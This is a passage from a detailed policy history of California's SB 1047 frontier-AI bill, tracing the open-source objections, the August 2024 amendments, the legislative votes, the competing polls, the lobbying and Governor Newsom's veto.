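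It is less clear how this applied to open models. A laboratory in Texas or France could have put a covered model's weights on a public website, where anyone in California could download them, without having any customers, staff or income in the state. Such a laboratory might not have been "doing business in California" in Wiener's sense, even though the bill's wording covered it. Neither side discussed this case, though it would have mattered more to open developers than where OpenAI had its head office.

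To show that companies do leave, a16z said that Apple, HP and Tesla had moved their headquarters out of California or built large sites elsewhere, and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. But the firm did not connect any of these moves to AI regulation. Wiener offered equally loose evidence, recalling past predictions that Miami and Austin would replace San Francisco and saying that San Francisco had recovered.

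The more relevant example in a16z's letter came from Europe. That summer Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, in the European Union, and Apple said it might delay some AI features there. a16z blamed EU regulation in both cases, although the law that affected Apple's decision dealt with the market power of large technology companies. Both companies held back products from a market without moving their offices. If Meta had responded to SB 1047 in the same way, it might have withheld a model's weights from everyone, since it cannot keep published weights out of one state.

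### Whether the bill could reach ordinary software

Y Combinator warned that courts could treat Google's search algorithm or a social network's recommendation system as a "frontier model", and claimed that they could easily apply the bill "to even pedestrian software". Wiener replied that SB 1047 did not use the term "frontier model". The phrase did appear in the names of two bodies the bill created, the Frontier Model Division and the Board of Frontier Models. But Wiener was right about the law, because a developer's duties depended on whether a model was a "covered model".

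The bill defined artificial intelligence broadly, as any "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. a16z complained that "outputs", "influence" and "environments" were all undefined, and that the bill might therefore cover "a wide array of ordinary tools". A search engine probably fits the definition, but the bill applied only to systems that also met its computing thresholds, and ordinary software falls far below them. The bill would have covered even a harmless recommendation system if training it had cost over $100 million and used over 10^26 operations, but a court could not have extended the bill to a small program by interpreting "outputs" broadly.

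The firm's complaint about "reasonable assurance" was much stronger, since the bill defined the phrase only by what it did not mean. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which were far friendlier to Wiener, made the same complaint six days later.

The July text offered some help with its vaguer terms. Developers had to consider guidance from the Frontier Model Division and from NIST, the federal standards agency. The Division also had to draft instructions that judges could give to juries in these cases, but the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, could reject them. As a16z pointed out, it might take years of lawsuits to settle what the words meant, and companies would have to decide what to release in the meantime. This uncertainty was a particular problem for open developers, who could not add safeguards to published copies if a court read the law more strictly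 than they had expected.

The firm added that vague laws may be unconstitutional, especially when they carry criminal penalties. The bill's only criminal penalty was for perjury, which has a settled meaning, though it was unclear what officers had to swear to. A company that failed to provide reasonable assurance would have faced a civil lawsuit.

### Promises to open developers

Wiener wrote that the bill had been "further amended to offer protections for open source". He cited an advisory council that would "advocate for and support" open-source AI and a seat for the open-source community on the new board. He also noted that the shutdown duty no longer applied to models that had left the developer's possession.

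a16z answered that the bill contained no specific protections for open models at all. It warned that the advisory committee's guidelines could only add to the burden on open developers, since the bill already set minimum rules for everyone. A developer that followed the bill but not the guidelines might be sued, because courts often use official guidance to decide what is reasonable.

Both sides exaggerated what the committee would do. Its listed tasks did not include advocacy, and its testing guidelines were only for open models that could not cause critical harm. Some covered models might have met that condition, so the guidelines could have applied to a few developers with duties under the bill, but those developers would have had little reason to fear a lawsuit over such models.

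The bill would have given open developers only one of the five votes on the board that supervised the Division's guidance. It also narrowed the shutdown duty, although a16z still disputed the duty's wording. But it still had no rule on whether publishing weights could count as reasonable.

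## August 2024: the amendments and the final votes

Scott Wiener made his largest concessions on 15 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 by 11 votes to 3. The new text came out on 19 August, and the Assembly amended it again on 22 August before both houses voted. The changes helped open developers somewhat, but the most influential letter on the amendments came from Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private.

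### Anthropic's proposal

On 23 July, Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, the committee's chair, that it did not support the bill as it stood but promised to do so if lawmakers made every change on its list. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the result.

Anthropic (2024) wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", which would require companies that spent over $100 million training a model to publish a safety and security protocol and be honest about whether they followed it. Anthropic objected to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state seek large penalties over an inadequate protocol when nobody had been hurt. It argued that nobody yet knew what a good protocol looked like. Its leaders had spent months drafting a similar policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. It said a state agency that had never built such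 a model might require the wrong precautions.

Anthropic proposed letting companies decide what went into their protocols. If a substandard protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability "even if the catastrophe was partly precipitated by a downstream actor".

Open developers had been asking for nearly the opposite. Anjney Midha of a16z wanted no liability for model developers at all, and Meta objected most to being held responsible for copies of its models that it could not control. Anthropic defended that responsibility, arguing that courts would not blame a laptop maker for an attack that a terrorist planned on its laptop, because the maker can't realistically prevent it. But developers can train a model to refuse destructive requests, so Anthropic said they have a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

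The comparison works for a company that runs its own model, but anyone can train the refusals out of an open model, so its developer is in much the same position as the laptop maker. Anthropic did not mention open models in this letter or in the one it sent in August.

### What the August text changed

Calvin's overview for the bill's sponsors covers each amendment, and Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) gives a shorter list. Several critics had asked for the amendments, including Andreessen Horowitz, which objected on 2 August to the bill's criminal penalties and vague duties.

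| Rule in the text of 3 July | Rule after the August amendments | Who had asked | Did it answer an open-source objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officers certified compliance under penalty of perjury | They signed a statement of compliance; the bill created no new crime | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator's founders, Andrew Ng | Yes, though the rule had worried closed developers just as much |
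| A new Frontier Model Division issued guidance and could revise the computing thresholds, under a five-member board | The Government Operations Agency did this work, under the same board with nine members | Anthropic wanted the Division abolished; Ng had criticised it; Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wanted limits on it | Partly; the open-source seat on the board already existed |
| The Attorney General could seek the main penalties for any violation | Only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk | Anthropic | Only slightly; liability after a disaster remained |
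| Developers gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Developers took "reasonable care", judged partly by the quality of their protocol | Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wanted the old phrase defined; Anthropic wanted the protocol to count | Partly; the bill still did not address whether publishing weights was reasonable |
| Developers specified their tests before training | They recorded them before release | Anthropic | No, though open developers would have benefited too |
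| Developers and cloud providers published uniform price schedules | Removed | Anthropic, along with start-ups and larger companies | No |

Of these, the change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" probably helped open developers most. "Assurance" sounds like a promise about what will happen, and nobody can promise what strangers will do with a model, but an open developer can document its own care before it publishes anything.

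The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had already added the board to the bill in June. The August amendments brought in members with expertise in weapons, critical infrastructure cybersecurity and AI safety, which cut the open-source community's share of the vote from a fifth to a ninth.

The Division's main powers also survived. They passed to the Government Operations Agency, which would now write binding rules for auditors as well. Anthropic had wanted the agency to have only the power to raise the threshold, so that it could remove models from the bill's scope but not add any. The transfer was probably meant partly to save money. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* reported that Wiener said he had made the amendments largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom at a time of large budget deficits.

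Under the amended bill, the Attorney General could seek penalties only if there was some harm or an imminent risk, which could fall well short of a catastrophe, and could still ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred. KQED therefore overstated the change when it reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

The injunction mattered more to open developers than to anyone else. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model fits that description unusually well, because nobody can take them back. The Attorney General would have had the best case for seeking an injunction just before an open release, and very little to gain from one afterwards.

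### What Anthropic got, and what open developers got

On 21 August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom about the amended bill. He called it "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". He thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain, and he did not ask Newsom to sign it.

The amendments met most of Anthropic's larger requests. They removed the Division, the perjury clause and the price schedules, narrowed the main penalties, and made the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. They also required developers to publish redacted protocols, as Anthropic had suggested, and adopted a version of its proposed floor on fine-tuning. The amendments set the floor at $10 million, while Anthropic had proposed $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

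In the August letter, Anthropic (2024) listed what it had not got:

- Large cloud providers still had to collect information about their customers, which it thought duplicated federal rules.
- Developers still had 72 hours to report a safety incident, where it had asked for 15 days.
- It still thought the whistleblower protections too broad, even though the amendments had eased the rules for contractors.
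- Auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including its language about reasonable care, under rules from a state agency. Amodei feared this could bring back some of the early enforcement that the amendments had cut.

He also partly blamed the bill's supporters for the fight, saying they had underrated the importance of avoiding unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process".

Open developers got less from the August changes. Besides the fine-tuning floor, their main gains were that the bill no longer listed shutting down or deleting a model among its remedies, and that it stated more clearly that a developer was responsible for a harm only if its model had materially enabled it. CalCompute moved to the University of California, which was supposed to make it more useful to academic and open-source researchers. The June amendments had already dealt with the shutdown of downloaded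 copies. Wiener told TechCrunch, in remarks quoted in Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, that the August amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry" and built on earlier changes he had made for the open-source community.

The open developers' central complaint remained, because a company could still be liable for what other people did with its published weights. Anthropic listed this as one of the bill's benefits, and Amodei wrote that developers "may share responsibility for foreseeable downstream risks". Wiener could not have fully met the requests of both Anthropic and the open developers.

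### Why most opponents stayed opposed

Eight groups, including Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the R Street Institute and the start-up founders' Context Fund, signed a letter on 27 August asking Newsom for a veto (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024). They accepted that supporters had adopted several amendments "in good faith", but thought the bill's basic problem was beyond repair because "it regulates model development instead of misuse" (NetChoice, 2024). Wiener could have narrowed developers' duties further, but removing them entirely would have made it a different bill. The groups also objected to the Government Operations Agency's power to revise the bill's definitions (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, 2024).

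Ng held the same view. He also told KQED, in line with the coalition letter of early summer, that researchers would find it harder to study advanced AI and spot its problems if developers released fewer open models. The strength of that argument depends on which models developers would have withheld. Researchers would lose a good deal if companies held back models that were merely hard to certify. They would lose less from a rule that stopped only models shown to be capable of helping make weapons, which they might still get to study under controlled access.

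Some objections did not reflect the amendments. As the veto decision approached, the AI Alliance wrote that it had raised concerns in May "and those concerns remain". The amendments had addressed several of them, though not the one about anticipating other people's modifications. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained of liability "regardless of culpability", although a developer that had taken reasonable care would have had a strong defence. Its complaint about requiring cloud providers to check their customers was accurate, and Anthropic shared it.

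Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, said the company agreed with Wiener's goals but remained concerned, "particularly on open source innovation". The Los Angeles Times (2024) published the comment on 16 August, but he had made it the week before, so it referred to the July text.

### The members of Congress

Zoe Lofgren had been the first in Congress to attack the bill, in a letter to Wiener on 7 August that dealt at length with open models. She argued that the bill would make original developers liable for misuse by others, and that "the natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models". She said smaller companies would then lose access to advanced models, which they had only because bigger companies gave them away. She also gave the same warning as Fei-Fei Li about the kill-switch requirement, although it no longer applied to downloaded copies.

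Her letter, on the House Science Committee's website, also cited the July report in which NTIA advised the federal government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict the weights for the time being. The report was good evidence about the models then available, but weaker evidence against SB 1047, which covered only larger models and whose testing rules would have been one way to monitor the risks.

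On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House, among them Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called the request an admittedly unusual move for members of Congress. Roll Call (2024) reported that, on open source, the members wrote that it was "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do with their products". They added that developers might have to invade users' privacy to certify how a model would be used. They wrote before the committee adopted its amendments, but even the July text did not require complete control. Their privacy point was stronger, since monitoring users is one of the few ways to catch misuse after release.

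Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, about the amended bill. They praised the "great improvements", especially public reporting, and supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill, for several reasons:

1. The science was not ready. Lawmakers lacked agreed standards, benchmarks and tests, so there was no evidence to support such a restrictive law.
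2. The bill would push developers of highly capable systems towards closed development, though openness was "critical to the transparency and safety of these systems".
3. It wouldn't work. Someone in another state could publish a dangerous modified model, and Californians could download it. To prevent weapons of mass destruction, the federal government should control the physical tools needed to make them.
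4. If only a few large firms had to comply, those firms could gain influence over the regulators.

The third argument is serious for open models, because weights published anywhere soon spread everywhere. But it also applies to national laws, and Lofgren and Eshoo wanted Congress to handle the subject. California also had more leverage than most states, since several of the companies able to spend $100 million on a training run were based there. Controls on laboratory equipment would help against biological weapons whether or not weights were published, but would do nothing about cyberattacks.

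In a footnote to the first argument, they cited a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo and wrote that rigorous statistics had "debunked" reports of emergent capabilities, meaning abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. They were in effect replying to Wiener, who had told the Senate that performance on individual tasks is hard to predict. But even if abilities grow smoothly, a larger model may still be dangerous, and someone has to test it to find out.

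Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed". She said it was "more harmful than helpful" to the aim of California leading in AI while protecting consumers, data and intellectual property, according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). The remarks quoted there and by KQED were about California's leadership and did not mention open models. Wiener was a possible rival to Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress, but Pelosi denied that this influenced her position. London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco and a longtime ally of Wiener, also asked for more work on the bill before legislators proceeded with it.

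### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI wrote to Wiener on 21 August, the same day Amodei wrote to Newsom. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that threats such as biological and nuclear weapons were matters of national security, and that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with them. He said that states competing for the same few experts would weaken that effort, and thought they should stick to issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

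OpenAI (2024) devoted one sentence to open source, in which Kwon wrote that balancing open and closed models involved "complex trade-offs that intersect with issues like investment rules and export controls", which federal authorities were best placed to manage. This did not defend open models, since a federal government with control over exports could restrict them far more tightly than California could. He also quoted Lofgren's warning, written before the August amendments, that companies might leave or withhold models.

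Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly true, though Kwon did object to the Attorney General and the new board overseeing safety protocols for weapons risks. He objected to who would oversee the protocols, but did not claim that OpenAI would be unable to comply. Amodei agreed that the federal government might be the better regulator in theory, but doubted that Congress would act in time. He thought serious misuse could be possible within one to three years.

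Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, then criticised the company's opposition to the bill and its approach to safety in a letter, which DailyAI reported on 26 August (*Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*, 2024).

### Elon Musk and the votes

Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains large models, supported the bill on the same day. He wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but California "should probably pass" it, since he had favoured regulating AI for over 20 years. Wiener said he and Musk were not fans of each other but agreed about AI safety. Musk's support made it harder to describe the bill as a plan by people who disliked technology, although he did not mention open models in the post.

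The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August by 48 votes to 16. Because the Assembly had amended the bill, it went back to the Senate, which agreed to the changes on 29 August by 30 to 9. Both dates appear in the California Legislature's enrolled text.

Some news reports gave the Assembly vote as 41–9. KQED used that figure in a photo caption and 41–16 in the article itself. The 41–9 count was probably taken when the bill reached the 41 votes it needed to pass in the 80-seat Assembly. Members can add or change votes later in the day if the result stays the same. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), the official record of roll calls, shows one member doing this on 28 August, when he withdrew his vote for a bill on alcoholic beverages. KQED's 41–16 would then combine the early yes count with the final no count, though KQED did not explain the discrepancy.

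Many members avoided taking a side. The Journal lists 77 members as present that morning, but only 64 voted on SB 1047. Under the 41-vote rule, not voting had the same effect as voting no but carried less risk of annoying either camp.

The Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, so support had fallen by only two votes. Opposition had risen by eight, mostly because far fewer senators sat out the second vote. The summer's campaign had won the bill's critics some support in the Capitol, but Wiener had lost few of his votes. The Senate's 30 votes were more than the 27 needed to override a veto, but the Assembly's 48 were six short of the 54 needed there.

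## September 2024: the appeals to the governor and the veto

After the final votes, only Governor Gavin Newsom could stop SB 1047. He had until 30 September to decide, and both sides spent the month writing to him, phoning his office and lobbying the people around him.

### Appeals for a veto

The open letter *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* had 228 signatures by the evening of 16 September, though at least four people had signed twice. The signatories told Newsom in a few sentences that the bill would stifle open-source AI and discourage investment and small businesses. The first three names were Berkeley professors, starting with Ion Stoica. Yann LeCun signed as a New York University professor, without mentioning his job at Meta. Seven people signed from Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and two from Nous Research, which fine-tunes open language models. Three signatories worked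 for a16z or its cryptocurrency arm.

Signatories could add a message to Newsom. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at Nvidia, wrote that the open community relies on models that big organisations train, and that the bill would make it "far too risky" for those organisations to publish weights. Cole Roberts, who runs the healthcare company Tulip Trials, wrote that his company could not do its work without open-source AI. Both feared that the bill would cut off their supply of free models, as Meta had warned in June, though neither claimed that it would regulate small companies.

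Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, said his company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. Moving would have helped Nous little, because the bill's definition of a developer did not depend on location. If Meta had stopped publishing its models, Nous would have lost access to them outside California too.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, raised a newer objection. He wrote that companies would have to guess what a court would consider reasonable, so the safest course would be to do what everyone else did, and safety practices would stop improving. The enrolled text partly supported his argument, because courts would have compared developers' protocols with one another. But courts would also have rewarded rigorous investigation of the risks, which would have favoured companies that did more than copy their rivals.

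Mozilla, which had asked for changes in August, now asked Newsom to "pursue alternatives". In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), it thanked Wiener for his improvements but predicted that the bill would make AI more closed and less safe. It gave one specific example, that the Board of Frontier Models would oversee the computing thresholds with no duty to relax them as AI proved safe. That was accurate, but the fixed $100 million minimum would still have exempted nearly all the start-ups and academics Mozilla was worried about.

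Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, made a stronger argument to Roll Call after the veto. He said that a developer could do the proper safety tests and still be liable if someone else modified its model and caused harm. Such a developer would probably have won in court but could not have been certain of it.

The AI Alliance said a veto would allow a more balanced approach and predicted that the bill would make people more dependent on proprietary systems. The US Chamber of Commerce had written to Newsom on 22 August, before the final votes, calling the bill premature and saying the bill would duplicate federal work (*Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song with the line "veto the chains that hold us down".

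### Appeals for a signature

On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom asking him to sign the bill. Many of them were disagreeing with their own employers, and they knew more than most people about how companies test AI models. But they were a small part of the workforce, and a few people at Meta and OpenAI signed the letter asking for a veto.

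More than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainers, including Pedro Pascal, Shonda Rhimes and Mark Hamill, also wrote to Newsom, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. They wanted him to look after everyone, not just "a few Silicon Valley giants". This answered Google well, but it did not address the concerns of the academics and small companies who said they depended on open models.

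On 17 September Wiener held an online press conference with the National Organization for Women, youth groups and doctors to urge Newsom to sign the bill. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's three sponsors listed among their allies the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the service workers' union SEIU, the Iron Workers and the state's labour federation. The sponsors also counted over 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September.

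Dean Ball thought this support had hurt the sponsors. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quoted, he wrote that many of the actors knew little about catastrophic risk and disliked AI in general. Some of them did have other reasons to worry about AI, such as having their voices copied. But people can reasonably support safety tests without being experts on biological weapons, and many of the founders who opposed the bill weren't experts on liability law either.

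### Polls

Both sides also publicised polls, and the results depended heavily on how the pollsters described the bill. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, Rosenblatt (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's pollster, first told people that AI could bring the state $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs. He then described SB 1047 as a law that would create a new state agency and could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars if they didn't "implement orders from state bureaucrats". The question also included a warning that such rules might drive companies out of California, and it didn't explain the bill's purpose.

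Rosenblatt's firm carried out the survey on 9–12 August, when the bill still created a new agency. By the time the Chamber promoted the results, just before the Assembly's final vote, the bill no longer created a separate agency. A company that could spend $100 million on training one model was also hardly a small start-up, and the fines were for breaking the bill's safety rules. Wiener told The American Prospect that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Chamber spokeswoman replied that the wording came directly from the bill.

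The supporters' polls had problems too. Economic Security Project Action, a group tied to one of the sponsors, commissioned a YouGov survey, published as *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). Respondents read that companies would have to test for catastrophic risks and add "reasonable safeguards", but saw no argument against the bill. When YouGov asked whether Newsom should sign or reject it, 80% chose signing, but there was no "not sure" option, and 10% had been unsure on the previous question. YouGov also told respondents that the bill "could have national impacts", which suggests that the sample was not limited to Californians.

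Daniel Colson, who supported the bill, and Ball, who had been attacking it since February, wrote the questions for the fairest poll together. Colson runs the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the pair told respondents that opponents feared the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. They also gave the supporters' case about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

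AIPI had included opposing arguments in its earlier survey, *SB1047 California Poll Topline* (2024), though it wrote that one without Ball.

| Poll (2024) | Who answered | What they heard about the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Safety case, then claims of red tape and "fear mongering" | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | Fines, bureaucrats and companies leaving; no purpose given | 28% | 46% |
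| Economic Security Project Action, 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters | Safety case only | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | Both cases, including harm to open-source AI | 62% | 25% |

The open-source argument did not persuade most voters when they heard it next to the argument for the bill. In the joint poll, 54% were more worried about bad actors using AI, and 31% about power concentrating in big companies and closed models. But respondents were reacting to one paragraph about a bill that many had probably never heard of, and AIPI itself acknowledged that voters cared less about AI than about other political issues. Newsom could veto a popular bill without much risk if few people would remember it at the next election.

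### Newsom's remarks on 17 September

Newsom discussed SB 1047 on 17 September in an on-stage interview with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at its annual Dreamforce conference. According to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024), Newsom said he wanted regulation that supported risk-taking "but not recklessness". He said SB 1047 made that difficult because of its possible outsized impact and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He also said he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, and that "I can't solve for everything."

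Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) left out Newsom's words about open source and emphasised his worry about California's position in the industry. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said. He called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical" and, on the same stage, signed several bills against election deepfakes. He still said he was undecided about SB 1047, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2024) noted a week later.

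Newsom's remark about the open-source community shows that he had heard the campaign's main argument and took it seriously enough to repeat it. It is less clear where he heard it. Both a16z and the signatories of the veto letter had used the phrase "chilling effect", but it is common in American politics. He could also have heard the argument from Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, who sent their August letter to his office as well as to Wiener, according to Mozilla (2024).

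The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that Newsom had watched two leaders in the field argue backstage at the conference about whether he should sign the bill. He told the paper, perhaps half joking, that the outcome of a bill like this could depend on how persuasive his most recent caller had been, an unusual admission for a governor still considering a bill.

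### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on Sunday 29 September. In his letter to the state Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he did not mention open source, open weights, fine-tuning or liability for modified copies. He came closest when he warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement".

Newsom wrote that the key question was whether to regulate models by their cost and computing power or by their "actual risks". In a sense, the bill did both. It used cost and computing power to decide which developers had to run tests, and the results then affected whether they could release their models. Regulating by risk alone would first require someone to measure the risk of every model, including those from universities and hobbyists. Cost was a crude filter, but it spared most developers that work.

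Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". His concern about smaller models is plausible. A modest model trained on biological data might be more useful to someone designing a pathogen than a huge chatbot, and SB 1047 would not have covered it. Newsom was right that the bill could not adapt to cheap but dangerous models, because its $100 million minimum training cost was fixed.

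Extending the bill to small models would have been worse for open developers, because most open models are small and the people who publish them often have little money for tests or lawyers. Open-source critics had spent the spring attacking the clause that covered cheaper models with similar performance, and Wiener removed it in June. According to Astral Codex Ten, nobody had opposed the bill because it left small models out; opponents had wanted assurances that it would apply only to big companies, and supporters had gladly given them. Zvi Mowshowitz thought it absurd that Newsom had worried about a chilling effect on small developers and then complained that the bill exempted them.

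Newsom's two positions are consistent if he wanted, like Andrew Ng, to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Size would then be the wrong test for any model, and publishing weights would carry no special duties. Some of the bill's supporters also called this the most generous reading of the veto.

Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 did not consider whether a system worked in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions", as long as a large system performed them. Regulating AI by how it is used makes sense for a hospital or a bank, but it would not have done much about the harms SB 1047 targeted, because someone planning an attack with downloaded weights would not follow rules for high-risk uses. Newsom's objection also misdescribed the bill, which required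 developers to assess a model before release and did not regulate each task a customer gave it.

Rules on use could also have burdened open developers. Mowshowitz expected California to end up with a long list of things that AI must not do, and thought publishers of open weights would be blamed when users ignored it. Ball, who had a similar fear, pointed out that one of Newsom's orders already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. The effect of such rules on open models would depend on whether the law held the user or the publisher responsible, and Newsom did not say which he preferred.

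Newsom wrote that regulation needed "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He mentioned guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing, and his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure. Lofgren and Eshoo had also argued that the science was not ready. Wiener replied that any suggestion the bill lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". He said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

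Nobody had trained a model large enough for the bill to cover, so there could be no direct evidence about such models. The tests the bill required would have produced some, and Newsom could have accepted them while objecting to the restrictions on release. But a California governor cannot veto only part of a policy bill, so he could not approve the tests without the restrictions.

Newsom rejected the opponents' arguments that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in national security risks. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. OpenAI, the US Chamber of Commerce and several members of Congress had wanted to leave the matter to the federal government.

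### What caused the veto

The documented evidence that the open-source campaign influenced Newsom is his remark at Dreamforce and the appeals that advocates sent to his office. There is also evidence that firms using the open-source argument hired professional lobbyists. The American Prospect, citing Fast Company, reported that a16z had hired Jason Kinney to lobby Newsom for a veto. Kinney was a friend of Newsom's whose birthday dinner had embarrassed the governor during the pandemic. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom's friendship with lobbyist who threw French Laundry party brings questions* (2020) reported that Kinney had advised Newsom while companies paid Kinney to influence the administration. Y Combinator also hired a lobbyist close to Newsom. None of this shows what the lobbyists told Newsom or whether it changed his mind.

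The campaigners gave themselves much of the credit for the veto. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng thanked Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, LeCun and Garry Tan, among others, and wrote that Fei-Fei Li and her Stanford institute had "connected with politicians". He singled out Martin Casado, an a16z partner, for organising the community. In December, Fortune (2024) described Casado's "winning crusade" against the bill, although Casado said that as a venture capitalist he was clearly biased and should not lead the debate on regulation.

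Other explanations for the veto fit the record at least as well. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, Politico, 2024) called it one of Newsom's "least surprising moves of the year" and emphasised his ties to the industry, the state's dependence on taxes from wealthy technology workers, and his interest in running for president. Tan opposed the bill, and the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman praised the veto. The investor Ron Conway, who had backed both Newsom and Wiener, also opposed the bill. He had given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. The supporters who spoke anonymously to Astral Codex Ten suspected that he had mattered more than a16z's noisier campaign, but that was a guess by people on the losing side.

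Google and Meta also had money and access. Together they spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. Newsom did not always side with them. That year he signed a law restricting "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of a trade group to which both belonged. But he also vetoed, for the second year running, a bill requiring human operators in heavy self-driving trucks, and that veto did not depend on an argument about open source.

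Nancy Pelosi was close to Newsom, and her opposition, together with the letter from eight House Democrats, made it easier for him to reject a bill that his own party had passed. Pelosi praised the veto less than an hour after he announced it. The members' involvement partly explains the veto separately from the open-source campaign, but it also partly reflects the campaign's influence, since they repeated its arguments. The House Democrats and Pelosi both cited Li's article. Lofgren and Eshoo also cited a Mozilla statement on openness when they wrote to the Assembly's Speaker. Money may have influenced these members too. The American Prospect calculated that Lofgren, Eshoo and Ro Khanna had received about $2.7 million over their careers from leading AI companies, AI investors and their employees. But all three represented parts of Silicon Valley, so they would have received money from its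 companies anyway.

The open-source campaign probably contributed to the veto, but there is no good evidence that it was decisive. Newsom had warned against over-regulating AI in May, before most of the campaign, and he had financial and political reasons to avoid a fight with the industry. The campaign probably helped most by giving opponents such as professors and Democratic politicians a case that did not sound like big companies protecting themselves. Newsom's veto message did not mention open source, but this is only slight evidence against the campaign's importance, because even some of the bill's opponents doubted that the message gave his full reasons.

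### The expert group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three academics would help lead the state's work on "responsible guardrails" for generative AI. They were Li, the Berkeley computing dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Tino Cuéllar, a member of a National Academy of Sciences committee on the ethics of computing. He also ordered state agencies to do more to assess possible catastrophic risks and promised to work with the legislature on a new bill the following year.

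Supporters of SB 1047 objected to Li's involvement. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action told White and Korte that it was "ironic" to ask outspoken opponents to design safety rules, and doubted that anything meaningful would result. Li answered that it would be ironic to write such rules without the people who build AI. She said that if leading a start-up was a conflict of interest, then so was working for the big technology companies, which had always had the largest say. Her point about those companies was fair, but she still had a conflict of interest because a16z had invested in her company. The group published its report in June 2025.

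## Laws after the veto: what was kept and what was dropped

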